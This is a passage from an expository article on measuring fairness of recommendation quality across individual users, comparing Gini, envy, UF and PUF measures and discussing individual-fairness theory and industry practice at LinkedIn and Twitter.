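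A third version uses the lowest quarter of scores. Diaz averages the worst score, the mean of the worst two, the mean of the worst three and so on, so the very worst scores count most. All 21 recommenders tied on this measure on the beer data. It would not separate recommenders on QK-video either, because even the best one gives 87 percent of users no hits.

Chance also distorts measures based on the worst-off users. In the Last.fm calculation, about a fifth of users would get no hits even if the system served everyone equally well, and such a measure would count them as the users the system had failed.

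### When unequal effectiveness is not unfair

Even a real and lasting difference in scores may not be unfair. Rampisela and colleagues mention users with few past interactions and users with very specific tastes, for whom few items are relevant.

Having little data is a fairly good excuse for giving new users worse recommendations, since nobody can recommend films well to a person who has rated only two. If her recommendations become as good as everyone else's after 30 ratings, the inequality is temporary and all users go through it. A researcher could allow for this by computing the Gini index separately for each group of users with records of similar length. But some users never rate 30 films, and poor early recommendations may be why they leave.

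In *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System*, Baidya, Patra and Dash (2026) try to compensate for short records by adding items to them. They select users who have few interactions or low NDCG, and use a second recommender to predict which unseen items each would like. They then add these items to the training data as if the user had chosen them, and retrain the system. If this helps that user or users as a whole, the user qualifies for extra items in the final training data. Users with shorter records get more. They aim to improve poor recommendations without deliberately making good ones worse.

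Fairness is harder to judge for users with rare tastes. Suppose a listener likes only Faroese folk music. If the catalogue has only three such albums, her P@10 will be low however good the recommender is, and NDCG largely corrects for this. But if the catalogue has 50 such albums and the recommender never finds them, she has a reasonable complaint. The tolerance for different tastes that makes envy an attractive measure also lets it miss this neglect if nobody else's list contains Faroese folk music either. She then scores 0 on every list, including her own, so her envy is zero.

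### Equality by serving everyone worse

Most of these measures can improve when nobody's recommendations do. Diaz gives an example with four users:

| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.182 |
| System 2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.173 |

The second system is fairer by both measures, although all four users are worse off under it. Leximin and the lowest score rank the first system higher, because its worst-served user gets 0.3 instead of 0.2.

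Do and colleagues measured how much making users' scores more equal might reduce the effectiveness of recommendations. They filled in the gaps in Last.fm and MovieLens 1M records with a model, treated the result as users' true preferences, and compared the best possible recommendations with ones chosen to make scores more equal. On Last.fm, equalising reduced total effectiveness by 10 percent and left 61 percent of users envious, meaning that they would have gained more than 0.05 from someone else's recommendations. On MovieLens, the loss was 5 percent and 13 percent of users were envious. The best possible recommendations caused no envy. These preferences are simulated, but the reason for the loss is general, because when some people's tastes are harder to satisfy, the system can make scores equal only by giving everyone else worse recommendations.

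Zero envy does not guarantee good recommendations. When Do and colleagues used a model so simple that it recommended the same items to everyone, envy was zero because no user could prefer another user's list to their own.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Many of these problems come from reducing thousands of scores to one number. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023), in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation*, argue that researchers should publish the distribution of scores as well as the average. They demonstrate this with 1,500 users of a film recommender, comparing an item-based nearest-neighbour method, matrix factorisation and a list of popular films. Their effectiveness score gives less credit to lower-ranked items.

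| | Average | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.061 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.173 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.057 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.163 |
| Popular films | 0.035 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.134 |

On average, the popular list appears a little over half as good as the other two, but the medians show that half of the users get practically nothing from it. Readers can draw conclusions from such a table whether they prefer to measure relative or absolute inequality, without first agreeing on an index.

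The researchers also plotted how much each user would gain or lose if the service replaced nearest neighbours with matrix factorisation. About 30 percent of users would get worse recommendations, even though average quality would rise. Comparing the two methods' Gini indices or standard deviations would not show this.

The overall advantage of matrix factorisation was not stable across 50 repeats of the experiment with different data splits and starting conditions. Percentiles also need to be checked for stability. A bootstrap, which recalculates them on many random resamples of the users, shows how much they depend on which users were in the test. Retraining on repeated splits shows how much they vary with the data split and starting conditions.

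## Should a fairness measure count how similar two users are?

Individual fairness originally meant treating similar people similarly, but the Gini index and the standard deviation ignore how similar users are. If one user has a P@10 of 0.8 and another has 0.2, the gap counts the same whether the two have watched a hundred of the same films or none.

### A limit on how far outcomes may differ

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the idea into a mathematical condition. For any two people x and y, it requires:

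D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two people, x and y, which is 0 if they are alike in every respect that matters for the task. M(x) is the system's treatment of x, expressed as the probability of each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two treatments. The treatment of two people may therefore differ by no more than the people themselves do.

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores. The distance between them is 0.01. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the distance ignores this because family wealth should not affect admission. An algorithm gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance. This difference of 0.2 is 20 times the permitted 0.01, so the algorithm violates the condition.

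Probabilities matter because a strict cut-off would usually break the rule. If two applicants are 0.01 apart and the cut-off falls between them, one has a chance of admission of 1 and the other has a chance of 0. To comply, a college would have to let the chance of admission rise gradually with merit. Fleisher cites an argument by Johnson and Jordan that such a rule would also forbid useful cut-offs such as a minimum driving age.

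A case close to recommendation prompted the paper. An advertising network used data such as location and shopping habits to sort website visitors into 66 groups, and a bank used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. Under the condition, similar visitors must have similar chances of being placed in each group.

Rampisela and colleagues adapt the condition to recommenders by comparing effectiveness scores instead of probabilities. If two users are 0.1 apart, P@10 scores of 0.5 and 0.6 are acceptable, but 0.5 and 0.7 are not. If the users are 1 apart, any two scores are acceptable.

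A measure that counts similarity depends on how it defines the distance between users. Dwork and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect which users are truly similar for the task, or the best approximation society can agree on. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Recommender researchers usually choose a standard formula and apply it to the interaction records.

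### UF: similar items for similar users

Rampisela and colleagues looked for attribute-free measures of individual user fairness published up to January 2025, and found only one that took similarity into account. This was UF, short for unfairness score, from Wu, Erickson and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Recommender Systems with Individual Fairness via Second-order Proximity Embedding*. It works in four steps:

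1. Compute how similar each pair of users is. Most of this score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items both users have interacted with divided by the number that either has. If one user watched films A, B, C and D and another watched C, D, E and F, it is 2/6 = 0.33. The rest depends on how closely the genres they watch match.
2. Keep only the pairs whose similarity is more than one standard deviation above the average.
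3. For each remaining pair, compare every item on one user's list with every item on the other's, and average the distances between the items' embeddings.
4. Multiply each pair's similarity by this distance, add up the results and take the logarithm.

Wu and colleagues also built a recommender, SkipHop, and added a penalty for unfairness to its training. On MovieLens 1M, the penalty lowered UF from 11.00 to 7.34, while the share of relevant items among 20 recommendations hardly changed (27.4 to 27.3 percent). UF is a logarithm, so the 33.3 percent decrease they report means little. The sum inside the logarithm fell by about 97 percent if they used natural logarithms, but Rampisela notes in her thesis that the base is unclear.

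Even a fall that large doesn't prove that similar users got more similar lists. SkipHop predicts interest by multiplying a user's embedding by an item's. Adding the same large numbers to every item's embedding would leave each user's ranking unchanged, but would bring all the items closer together and so lower UF. The 2026 study avoids this problem because it represents each item by the users who interacted with it.

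Another problem is that the third step makes varied lists look unfair even when everyone gets the same one. Suppose two users receive the same ten films, and no two of the films have any viewers in common, so the distance between any two different films is 1. Of the 100 comparisons between the lists, 10 match a film with itself, at a distance of 0, and 90 match it with a different film. The average distance is 0.9, although the lists are identical.

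UF also doesn't measure whether users like their recommendations. The score can rise when two similar users get different films, even if they enjoy them all, and may barely change when a list suits only one of them.

### PUF: equal quality for similar users

PUF (Pairwise User unFairness), which Rampisela and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the distance between two lists with the gap between two effectiveness scores:

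PUF = (sum over all pairs of users of similarity × gap in effectiveness) / (number of pairs)

Similarity and effectiveness both range from 0 to 1, so PUF does too. A lower score means greater fairness. With m users there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

The formula in the paper looks slightly different. It multiplies by 2/(m(m − 1)), which is the same as dividing by the number of pairs, but its sum runs over every user and every other user, so each pair is included twice. Read literally, it would give a PUF of 2 for two identical users with scores of 1 and 0, although the maximum given in the paper is 1. According to a footnote in the final version, the sum is divided by the number of pairs to obtain a mean, and Rampisela and colleagues describe PUF in their conference slides as an "average across all user pairs". Each pair should therefore count once, as it does in the examples here.

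Take three invented users, Ada, Ben and Cleo, with P@10 scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Pair | Gap in P@10 | Similarity if Ada and Ben are alike | Similarity if Ben and Cleo are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben and Cleo | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **PUF** | | **0.20** | **0.04** |

If Ada and Ben are alike, PUF is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0)/3 = 0.20. If Ben and Cleo are alike instead, PUF is (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0)/3 = 0.04. The standard deviation is 0.28 and the Gini index is 0.33 in both cases, because the scores are the same.

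The distinction makes sense. It is hard to explain why the service works for Ada and not for Ben if they have watched nearly the same films. But if Ada has little in common with the other two, her films may be easier to predict.

PUF can also detect unfairness that group averages hide. Dwork and colleagues worried about systems that treat two groups equally on average but treat members of one group arbitrarily. Suppose a service gives excellent lists to a random half of its female users and useless ones to the other half. If the average for women equals the average for men, the gender gap is 0, but many women with similar histories get very different service, which raises PUF. Researchers can detect this without knowing which users are women.

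### Seven recommenders on four datasets

Rampisela and colleagues also compared PUF with the older measures in their tests on Last.fm, QK-video and MovieLens 10M and 20M. They computed four versions of PUF by pairing either P@10 or NDCG, which measure effectiveness, with either Jaccard or cosine similarity between users. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared items by the square root of the product of the two record lengths. For the two users who have four films each and share two, it is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5. The researchers then rescaled the similarities so that the least similar pair in each dataset scored 0 and the most similar scored 1.

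The table shows how closely the older measures' rankings of the seven recommenders matched PUF's. It gives the lowest and highest Kendall's tau across all datasets and versions.

| Compared with PUF | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.62 to 1 |
| UF | −0.52 to 0.14 |
| Envy measures | −0.81 to 0.24 |
| Gini index | −1 to −0.24 |
| Effectiveness measures | −1 to −0.33 |

Rampisela and colleagues treat two rankings as equivalent if tau is at least 0.9, which with seven recommenders allows one pair to swap places. They stress that most of the rankings based on standard deviation fall below this threshold. But 14 of the 32 comparisons meet it, so standard deviation, an older and much simpler measure, often leads to the same conclusion.

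The last row is more worrying because on QK-video and MovieLens 20M, PUF ranks the seven recommenders in exactly the reverse order of their P@10. A developer who chose the fairest recommender by PUF on either dataset would get the one with the fewest relevant recommendations. This would also happen on MovieLens 10M, although the two rankings there are not exact opposites.

The choice between Jaccard and cosine similarity affects PUF scores much more than the ranking of recommenders. For the user-based nearest-neighbour model on MovieLens 10M, PUF is 0.049 with cosine similarity and 0.030 with Jaccard, both using P@10. Adding film genres to the similarity also changes the scores without changing the order of the recommenders, according to Rampisela's thesis. PUF values from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies define similarity the same way. Even then, rescaling each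 dataset separately makes comparisons between datasets unreliable.

At this scale, PUF took 3 to 36 seconds to compute per recommender, while UF took 15 to 23 minutes and the envy measures up to 34 minutes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users, so a service with a million users would have about 80,000 times as many pairs as QK-video. Such a service could estimate PUF from a random sample of pairs.

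### Tests with invented similarities

Both PUF and the standard deviation rise and then fall as the share of badly served users grows. Rampisela and colleagues also tested how PUF responds to similarity between users. They kept the real recommendations of one recommender, drew artificial similarities from several distributions, and assigned them to pairs of users at random. PUF fell as the share of dissimilar pairs grew, while the standard deviation stayed the same.

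When similarities are random, PUF is roughly the average similarity multiplied by the average gap, so it has to fall when the average similarity falls. The test confirms that PUF depends on similarity, but it can't show that this makes PUF a better measure of fairness.

In a second, more informative test, the researchers matched the same set of similarities with the same set of gaps in effectiveness in two ways. In the fairest arrangement, the most similar pairs of users had the smallest gaps, and in the least fair, they had the largest. PUF was close to 0 in the fairest arrangement and clearly higher in the least fair. UF was about 0.8 in both, so it could not distinguish between them.

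Even in the least fair arrangement, PUF stayed below 0.2. A score of 0.1 may therefore look low but be more than half of the maximum for that dataset. (The ceiling also supports counting each pair once. For the similarities in this test, a rough calculation puts the highest possible score at about 0.16 if each pair counts once and 0.32 if it counts twice.)

### How much does similarity change the result?

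The published results can be used to check whether the similarity weights affect the comparison of real recommenders. The average gap between two users' scores equals twice the Gini index times the average score, apart from a negligible correction. If PUF divided by this gap is nearly the same for every recommender, weighting by similarity does little more than multiply each recommender's average gap by the same constant. The table shows this calculation for MovieLens 10M, using P@10 and cosine similarity.

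| Recommender | Average P@10 | Average gap | PUF | PUF / average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 0.107 | 0.158 | 0.036 | 0.230 |
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.045 | 0.230 |
| NMF | 0.143 | 0.197 | 0.046 | 0.232 |
| BPR | 0.146 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.234 |
| NGCF | 0.146 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| User-based nearest neighbours | 0.153 | 0.211 | 0.049 | 0.234 |
| NCL | 0.154 | 0.211 | 0.050 | 0.236 |

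(MVAE, NMF, NGCF and NCL are neural recommenders, and BPR learns to rank the items a user chose above those the user did not.)

The last column varies by less than 3 percent. On MovieLens 20M it varies by less than 1 percent, from 0.248 to 0.250, and the average gap puts all seven recommenders in the same order as PUF does. A researcher comparing these recommenders could have ignored similarity and reached almost the same conclusions. Service might still be more equal, or less equal, between similar users than between dissimilar ones, but if so, the pattern was much the same for every recommender.

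One likely reason is that these recommenders work only from past interactions. A nearest-neighbour method gives two users with identical records identical lists, so any gap between their scores comes from what they watched afterwards. PUF therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the recommender is least able to treat differently. PUF might be more useful for a system that also uses other information, such as a gender field, because such a system could treat users with the same history differently.

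MVAE is the least effective recommender in the table but looks the fairest. PUF measures absolute gaps, and MVAE's gaps are smaller mainly because its scores are lower. Dividing PUF by the average P@10 gives 0.34 for MVAE and 0.32 or 0.33 for the others, so MVAE is the least fair of the seven in relative terms.

On QK-video, every version of PUF is 0.0003 or less for every recommender. The item-based nearest-neighbour model gives only 4 percent of users a relevant video, yet its PUF rounds to 0.0000 when effectiveness is measured by P@10. The scores are tiny because users have little in common. The dataset has 6,423 videos and about 11 interactions per user, so most pairs of users probably have no videos in common.

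Rampisela and colleagues argue that when most users are this dissimilar, measures such as the standard deviation make a system look less fair than it is. That would be right if the users really had different needs. But two people may have no videos in common because each has shared only 11, so their records are weak evidence of whether their tastes differ. A PUF near 0 can mean that similar users get equal service, or that the data contain hardly any similar users to compare.

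Dividing by the sum of the similarities instead of the number of pairs would help with part of this problem. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the similarities sum to 1.1, so the two results would be 0.60/1.1 = 0.55 and 0.12/1.1 = 0.11. This version gives the average gap among similar users and doesn't shrink just because such users are rare. But with very few similar pairs, the result would depend heavily on chance.

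### When two groups have separate tastes

Suppose a film service has 50 users who watch only Korean films and 50 who watch only Danish ones. The first group has a P@10 of 0.8 and the second 0.2. No film appears in both groups' histories, so any two users from different groups have a similarity of 0.

PUF is then 0, the score of a perfectly fair system. Within each group, everyone gets the same quality, so the gaps are 0. Two users from different groups always have a gap of 0.6, but PUF multiplies it by their similarity, which is 0. The standard deviation and the Gini index are both 0.30, and comparing the group averages would reveal the gap of 0.6.

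Complete separation is an extreme case, but partial separation has a similar effect. The table assumes that members of the same group have a similarity of 0.5.

| Similarity between members of different groups | PUF |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.152 |

The service is equally good or bad for everyone in all four rows. The only difference is how much the groups' histories overlap.

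Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score as fair on PUF even if it gave bad recommendations to everyone with niche tastes and good ones to everyone with mainstream tastes, and they recommend using group measures as well. Collaborative filtering often makes poor recommendations to people because the data contain few users like them, and PUF gives those same people little weight for the same reason. A user with no similar users adds nothing to the sum, however poor her recommendations are.

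Newcomers are in much the same position. If a new user has watched two films and a regular user has watched 50, including those two, their Jaccard similarity is only 2/50 = 0.04, so they count as very different even if their tastes are identical. This is deliberate, since Rampisela and colleagues do not think users with little data can expect the same quality as others. PUF is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks a service owes newcomers more than that.

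The problem is most serious where past unfairness caused the separation. On a job board that has long shown women and men different vacancies, the two groups' application records may hardly overlap. If the board then gives women worse recommendations, PUF gives that gap little weight because the women's records look so different from the men's.

The general condition has the same limitation. Dwork and colleagues show that it guarantees two groups similar outcomes only if the groups are close together in earthmover distance, which is roughly the average distance members of one group would have to move to match the other. The Korean and Danish film fans are as far apart as possible, so the condition permits any gap between their outcomes. For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues propose imposing equal outcomes as a separate requirement while keeping the treatment of individuals as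 consistent as possible.

The definition of similarity in "Fairness Through Awareness" could also reduce the problem, because it is allowed to use sensitive attributes, which is the "awareness" in the title. A job board could decide, for example, that a woman who applied for care jobs and a man who applied for warehouse jobs are similar if they have the same qualifications and experience. But the job board would need to know more about them than their interaction records contain, and an attribute-free measure can't use that information.

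### Is treating similar people similarly enough?

Fleisher argues that individual fairness is useful evidence about unfairness but can't serve as its definition. He gives four reasons, which apply to recommenders to different degrees.

A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, because it treats everyone the same. Fleisher thinks the applicants who could have succeeded still have a legitimate complaint. A recommender that gives everyone ten irrelevant items likewise has a PUF of 0. Fleisher rejects the reply that such a system is bad or unjust but not unfair, because calling the rejection unfair seems quite natural and a definition of fairness that permits obvious wrongs is of little practical use. For recommender research, what to call the problem matters less than the remedy, which is to report effectiveness alongside fairness.

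More fundamentally, similarity depends on moral judgments that the condition doesn't supply. Fleisher compares two admissions systems that both use race. One has learned from past admissions decisions to prefer white applicants, and it predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. With a suitable distance, both satisfy the condition, so telling them apart requires having already decided which use of race is fair.

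Fleisher considers the reply that a distance is still a useful way to combine judgments people have already made, and that the condition then helps to find cases that conflict with those judgments. He finds this promising, although it means that the condition can't define fairness. The reply is harder to apply to PUF, because Jaccard similarity counts shared films and doesn't combine anyone's judgments about fairness. PUF assumes that two people who share half their films deserve a guarantee of equal service and that two who share none do not, but nobody has argued for this separately.

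He also argues that for some tasks no accurate distance can exist. Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions, have the same grades and test scores, and an admissions committee can't decide between them. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 20 points more, and the committee still can't decide. If being undecided means that the two applicants are equally far from the ideal student, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as Claire was before the retake and as Claire is after it. But Claire has clearly moved closer, and no set of distances can meet all three conditions.

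This argument is less convincing. The committee may be undecided because its judgments are imprecise. Bridget and Claire then need only be at roughly the same distance, and 20 points can be too few to settle the matter. Fleisher considers ranking people by similarity without assigning numbers, but notes that a ranking can't show how large the differences are. The problem hardly arises for PUF, since counting shared films always produces a number, but that number may have no moral significance.

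The fourth reason, bias in human judgments of similarity, concerns one way of obtaining the distance.

### Satisfying the condition while hurting a group

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness partly because a system can meet a group standard while treating people within the groups badly. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that, conversely, someone can manipulate a system to make it worse for one group while keeping it individually fair.

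The method relies on the condition only limiting how far apart two people's scores may be, so any change that never moves two scores further apart preserves it. Suppose a hiring system gives all ten people in one group a score of 0.5, while a second group has five people at 0.7 and five at 0.3. The employer then sets every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4 and lowers every higher score by 0.1.

| | Before | After |
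|---|---|---|
| First group, all ten people | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second group, five people | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Second group, the other five | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **First group's average** | **0.50** | **0.40** |
| **Second group's average** | **0.50** | **0.45** |

No two people's scores are further apart than they were, so the system is still individually fair if it was before. But the groups no longer have equal averages. The change hurts the first group more because its members are concentrated in the range the employer targeted. Räz also describes a "folding" of the scores, which reverses the order of people within a range, putting weaker candidates ahead of stronger ones without violating individual fairness.

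The same trick works against PUF. PUF can't rise if no gap between two users grows, and here it would fall if at least one pair whose gap shrank had a similarity above 0. A recommender could produce such a change unintentionally, for example through an update that lowers recommendation quality for a range of users in which one group is common. Räz's method only works when the groups have different distributions of scores. A direct comparison of group averages would also reveal the change.

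Räz also shows that with some distances, every possible system satisfies the condition. Suppose a dataset describes people in so much detail that no two are the same, and the distance is 0 for identical people and 1 for any other pair. Every two people are then 1 apart, so the condition allows them to receive completely different treatment.

Interaction records come close to this situation. The attack on the Netflix data worked because almost no record closely resembled any other. Jaccard and cosine similarity are less strict than a distance of either 0 or 1 because they count partial overlap. But as records become more varied, most similarities approach 0 and the measure has less to compare, as the scores on QK-video show.

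Räz connects the result with a dispute about whether individual fairness is really individual. Binns argued in 2020 that it is a form of group fairness, because it groups together people with the same recorded features. Räz replies that it becomes fully individual if the features are detailed enough to distinguish any two people. But it then places no restriction on the system. To restrict a system, the distance has to ignore some differences between people, and someone has to choose which differences to ignore.

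### Asking people who is similar

Dwork and colleagues called justifying the distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Many people could judge whether two applicants deserve the same treatment, but few could say that they are 0.13 apart. Fleisher describes several attempts to build a distance from such judgments. Ilvento (2020) uses human judges' assessments of how similar individuals are. The method of Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) can also use hand-picked groups of examples that should be treated similarly.

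*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) turns to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of converting comparisons into scores. In general, the model gives each option a strength s, and the probability that a judge chooses option a over option b is:

s_a / (s_a + s_b)

Suppose judges see two pairs of applicants and say which pair is more alike. If they choose the first pair 75 times out of 100, its estimated strength is three times that of the second. People find such comparisons much easier than assigning a number, and the model can combine many inconsistent answers. But the strengths are only relative, so someone still has to decide how equally to treat applicants with a given degree of similarity.

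Fleisher's remaining objection, of four, is that more judges do not necessarily produce a fairer distance. Suppose the true distance between two applicants is 0.1, and each of 100 judges makes a random error, typically of 0.2. Their average is usually within about 0.02 of the truth. If every judge also adds 0.15 because the applicants have different ethnic backgrounds, the average is about 0.25, however many judges there are, and the condition permits a gap in treatment two and a half times as large as it should. Fleisher recommends also checking group averages, which may reveal a bias that the judges share.

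Similarity is harder to judge in recommender systems, because a judge can compare two college applicants from a page of facts each, but the average user in the filtered MovieLens 10M data has 109 films. It would probably be easier to ask people how much worse a user's recommendations may be for reasons such as a short record or a taste for obscure films. A researcher could base the distance between users on those answers instead of on shared films. The Korean and Danish film fans would then count as similar if they had equally long records and equally large catalogues to choose from, and the gap of 0.6 between them would count in full.

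## Does equal service across individuals also protect groups?

A service that doesn't know its users' sensitive attributes can still measure and try to reduce inequality between individuals. Doing so doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between women and men or between ethnic groups, as the example of the six invented users shows. If it did, the missing attributes would matter much less.

| | Women's P@10 | Men's P@10 | Gini index | Gap between averages |
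|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grouping | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Same scores, regrouped | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Regrouped, then evened out within groups | 0.73 each | 0.27 each | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Original grouping, after an update | 0.6 each | 0.4 each | 0.10 | 0.20 |

As before, regrouping the users changes the gap but not the Gini index. Evening out the scores within each group lowers the index but does not change the gap. Ghosh and colleagues make the same two points with another toy example. The last row is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the index. Inequality between individuals is more than two thirds lower than in the first row, but women and men no longer get equally good recommendations.

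### How large a gap can a low Gini index hide?

Perfect equality between individuals does protect groups, because if everyone has the same score, every group has the same average. Short of that, the Gini index still limits the gap. For two groups, one of which makes up a share w of all users:

gap ≤ Gini × average score / (w × (1 − w))

The index counts the differences between all pairs of users. Pairs with one user from each group must differ, on average, by at least the gap between the group averages.

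For two groups of equal size, w × (1 − w) is 0.25, so the gap among the six users can't exceed 0.32 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.64. If a developer reduced the Gini index to 0.05 at the same average, the limit would be 0.10. A very low Gini index therefore protects large groups.

It protects small groups much less. Suppose that 20 of a service's 1,000 users belong to an ethnic minority and get nothing relevant, while the other 980 all have a P@10 of 0.5. The Gini index is only 0.02, but the gap is 0.5. (PUF could even be 0 here, if the minority's tastes don't overlap with anyone else's.)

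Real recommenders also have much higher Gini indices than 0.05. The nearest-neighbour model on Last.fm had an index of 0.51 and an average P@10 of 0.153, which limits the gap between two groups of equal size to 0.31. But with that average, the gap could not exceed 0.306 even if one group's P@10 were zero, so the index does not narrow the range of possible gaps. Group gaps might still tend to shrink when individual inequality does, but that would have to be tested with data.

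### Reviewing experiments at LinkedIn

LinkedIn has used an inequality measure, the Atkinson index, to review changes to its site. It runs A/B tests, which give a new version to some members at random and the old version to others. Companies usually compare the average results of the two sets. But average visits can double because everyone visits twice as often, or because some people visit four times as often while others visit less. In *Fairness through Experimentation*, Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) therefore also compared the Atkinson index of the two sets, using measures such as visits, page views and job applications. They did this for every experiment LinkedIn had run over a year.

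They proposed setting the index's parameter by asking how far someone would let total visits fall to spread them more evenly across members. For example, a company might expect a million visits a week, with half of its members making 95 percent of them. Its engineers can reduce that half's share to 70 percent, but total visits will fall. Someone who would accept a total as low as about 750,000 has a parameter of 0.5.

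Saint-Jacques and colleagues interpret a 0.01 rise in the index to mean that a person with those preferences would rather lose 1 percent of visits than launch the feature. By their formula, the acceptable loss is 0.01/(1 − index), so this interpretation is accurate only when inequality is low. At an index of 0.6, the acceptable loss would be 2.5 percent.

They also estimated the effect on the whole site, because an experiment can reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it overall. Suppose eight of ten members visit once a month, one visits 5 times and one visits 9 times. A feature offered only to the last two raises the 5 visits to 8. The Atkinson index, with a parameter of 0.5, falls from 0.02 to almost 0 for those two but rises from 0.20 to 0.24 for all ten.

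Every month, a LinkedIn team picked out the experiments that most increased or reduced inequality and met the people running them. One experiment tested notifications that told job seekers about a suitable vacancy within minutes of its posting. The notifications reduced inequality in engagement and in job applications, and helped poorly connected members more than well-connected ones. LinkedIn multiplied the published effects by a random number for confidentiality, so their size is unknown. The team behind the notifications invested further in the same direction. Another experiment promoted a feature without hurting the rest of the site on average, but it increased inequality in engagement, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

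This is good evidence that a company can use such a measure routinely and that it detects things averages miss. It is less clear whether it detects harm to groups. Saint-Jacques and colleagues argue that it will probably detect a feature that widens the gap between any two classes of users. But the update in the last row of the first table opens a gap of 0.20 while the Atkinson index falls from 0.10 to 0.01, which LinkedIn's reviewers would have seen as an improvement. An A/B test also misses any long-standing gap that is the same in both versions of the site.

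Engagement is also an imperfect measure of service. LinkedIn found that bundling notifications reduced inequality in engagement because it mainly affected the most engaged members, which doesn't mean anyone else was better served. A job seeker who is served well may also visit less because they found work quickly.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues present the method as a complement to group comparisons. When they found an increase in inequality, they usually recommended looking for the groups behind it, such as members in different countries or with weaker networks. Used this way, the index can detect a rise in inequality, but finding out who is affected still requires data about users.

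### Attention on Twitter

Twitter's researchers studied inequality among people who write posts, not among readers, but their work led to the most direct test of whether individual and group inequality rise and fall together.

In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) measured the attention that more than 100 million authors received for posts written in August 2021. They counted a view when at least half of a post was on screen for half a second, and also counted likes, replies and several kinds of sharing. For every kind of attention, the Gini index was above 0.95 and the top 1 percent of authors received more than 70 percent of the total.

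They then grouped the views by why Twitter had shown the post. Views were more unequal when the reader didn't follow the author. The difference was large for authors with few followers and almost disappeared for those with the most. A developer could use this comparison to find the algorithms that contribute most to inequality, although Lazovich and colleagues note that the network's structure may explain part of it.

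Of the seven measures they compared, they rated the top 1 percent's share highest, partly because it is easy to explain to colleagues. They rated the Gini and Atkinson indices low on ease of explanation. They were building tools to bring such measures into product development and planned to add the measures to A/B tests, but they report no product decisions that had already resulted from this work. They also state that these measures can never fully replace comparisons between groups.

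### Do individual and group inequality move together?

Ghosh and colleagues tested this on Twitter accounts that other researchers had matched to US voter records. They kept authors who posted in every month of 2021, which left about 174,600 people and 269 million posts. For each day, they added up the likes and retweets each author received and calculated two measures that need no sensitive attributes, the Gini index and the share going to the top 1 percent of authors.

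They also averaged the engagement within groups defined by gender, race, age or political affiliation, and by pairs of these attributes. They summarised the differences between groups in two ways:

- The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of a group's average from the mean of all the group averages.
- Inverse min/max (IMM) is 1 minus the lowest group average divided by the highest, so it depends only on the two extremes.

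Finally, they used Spearman's rho to check whether days with more inequality between individuals also had larger differences between groups.

The attribute-free inequality measures mostly correlated with the measures of group differences. For groups based on one attribute, the correlation with MAD reached 0.61, and for pairs of attributes it reached 0.78. Correlations with IMM were weaker. Political affiliation, alone or combined with age, had no significant correlation with either attribute-free measure. Ghosh and colleagues recommend inequality measures as a potentially useful stand-in for average differences between groups when a company can't measure those directly.

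A correlation across days only weakly supports that recommendation, because MAD is measured in raw likes and retweets and doesn't show which group is favored. The table gives invented data for three days on a site with 500 women and 500 men.

| | Women's average | Men's average | Gini index | MAD | IMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8 | 12 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Busy day | 16 | 24 | 0.50 | 4 | 0.33 |
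| One woman's post goes viral | 18 | 12 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.33 |

On the busy day, one author in ten in each group gets 11 times the usual engagement and the rest get the usual amount. Men still receive 60 percent of the total, but MAD doubles because the total has doubled. On the third day, one woman receives 5,000 extra likes. This raises the Gini index and MAD even though women are now ahead and nothing has changed for the other 999 people. Over a year of such days, the Gini index and MAD would rise and fall together, but nobody could tell from them whether the site treats women worse than men.

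IMM is a ratio, so it doesn't grow with the total. Its weaker correlations would be expected if busy days explain part of the result. They could also be weaker because IMM uses only the highest and lowest groups, which makes it noisy. Ghosh and colleagues could separate these explanations by dividing each group's average by the overall average for the day and repeating the analysis.

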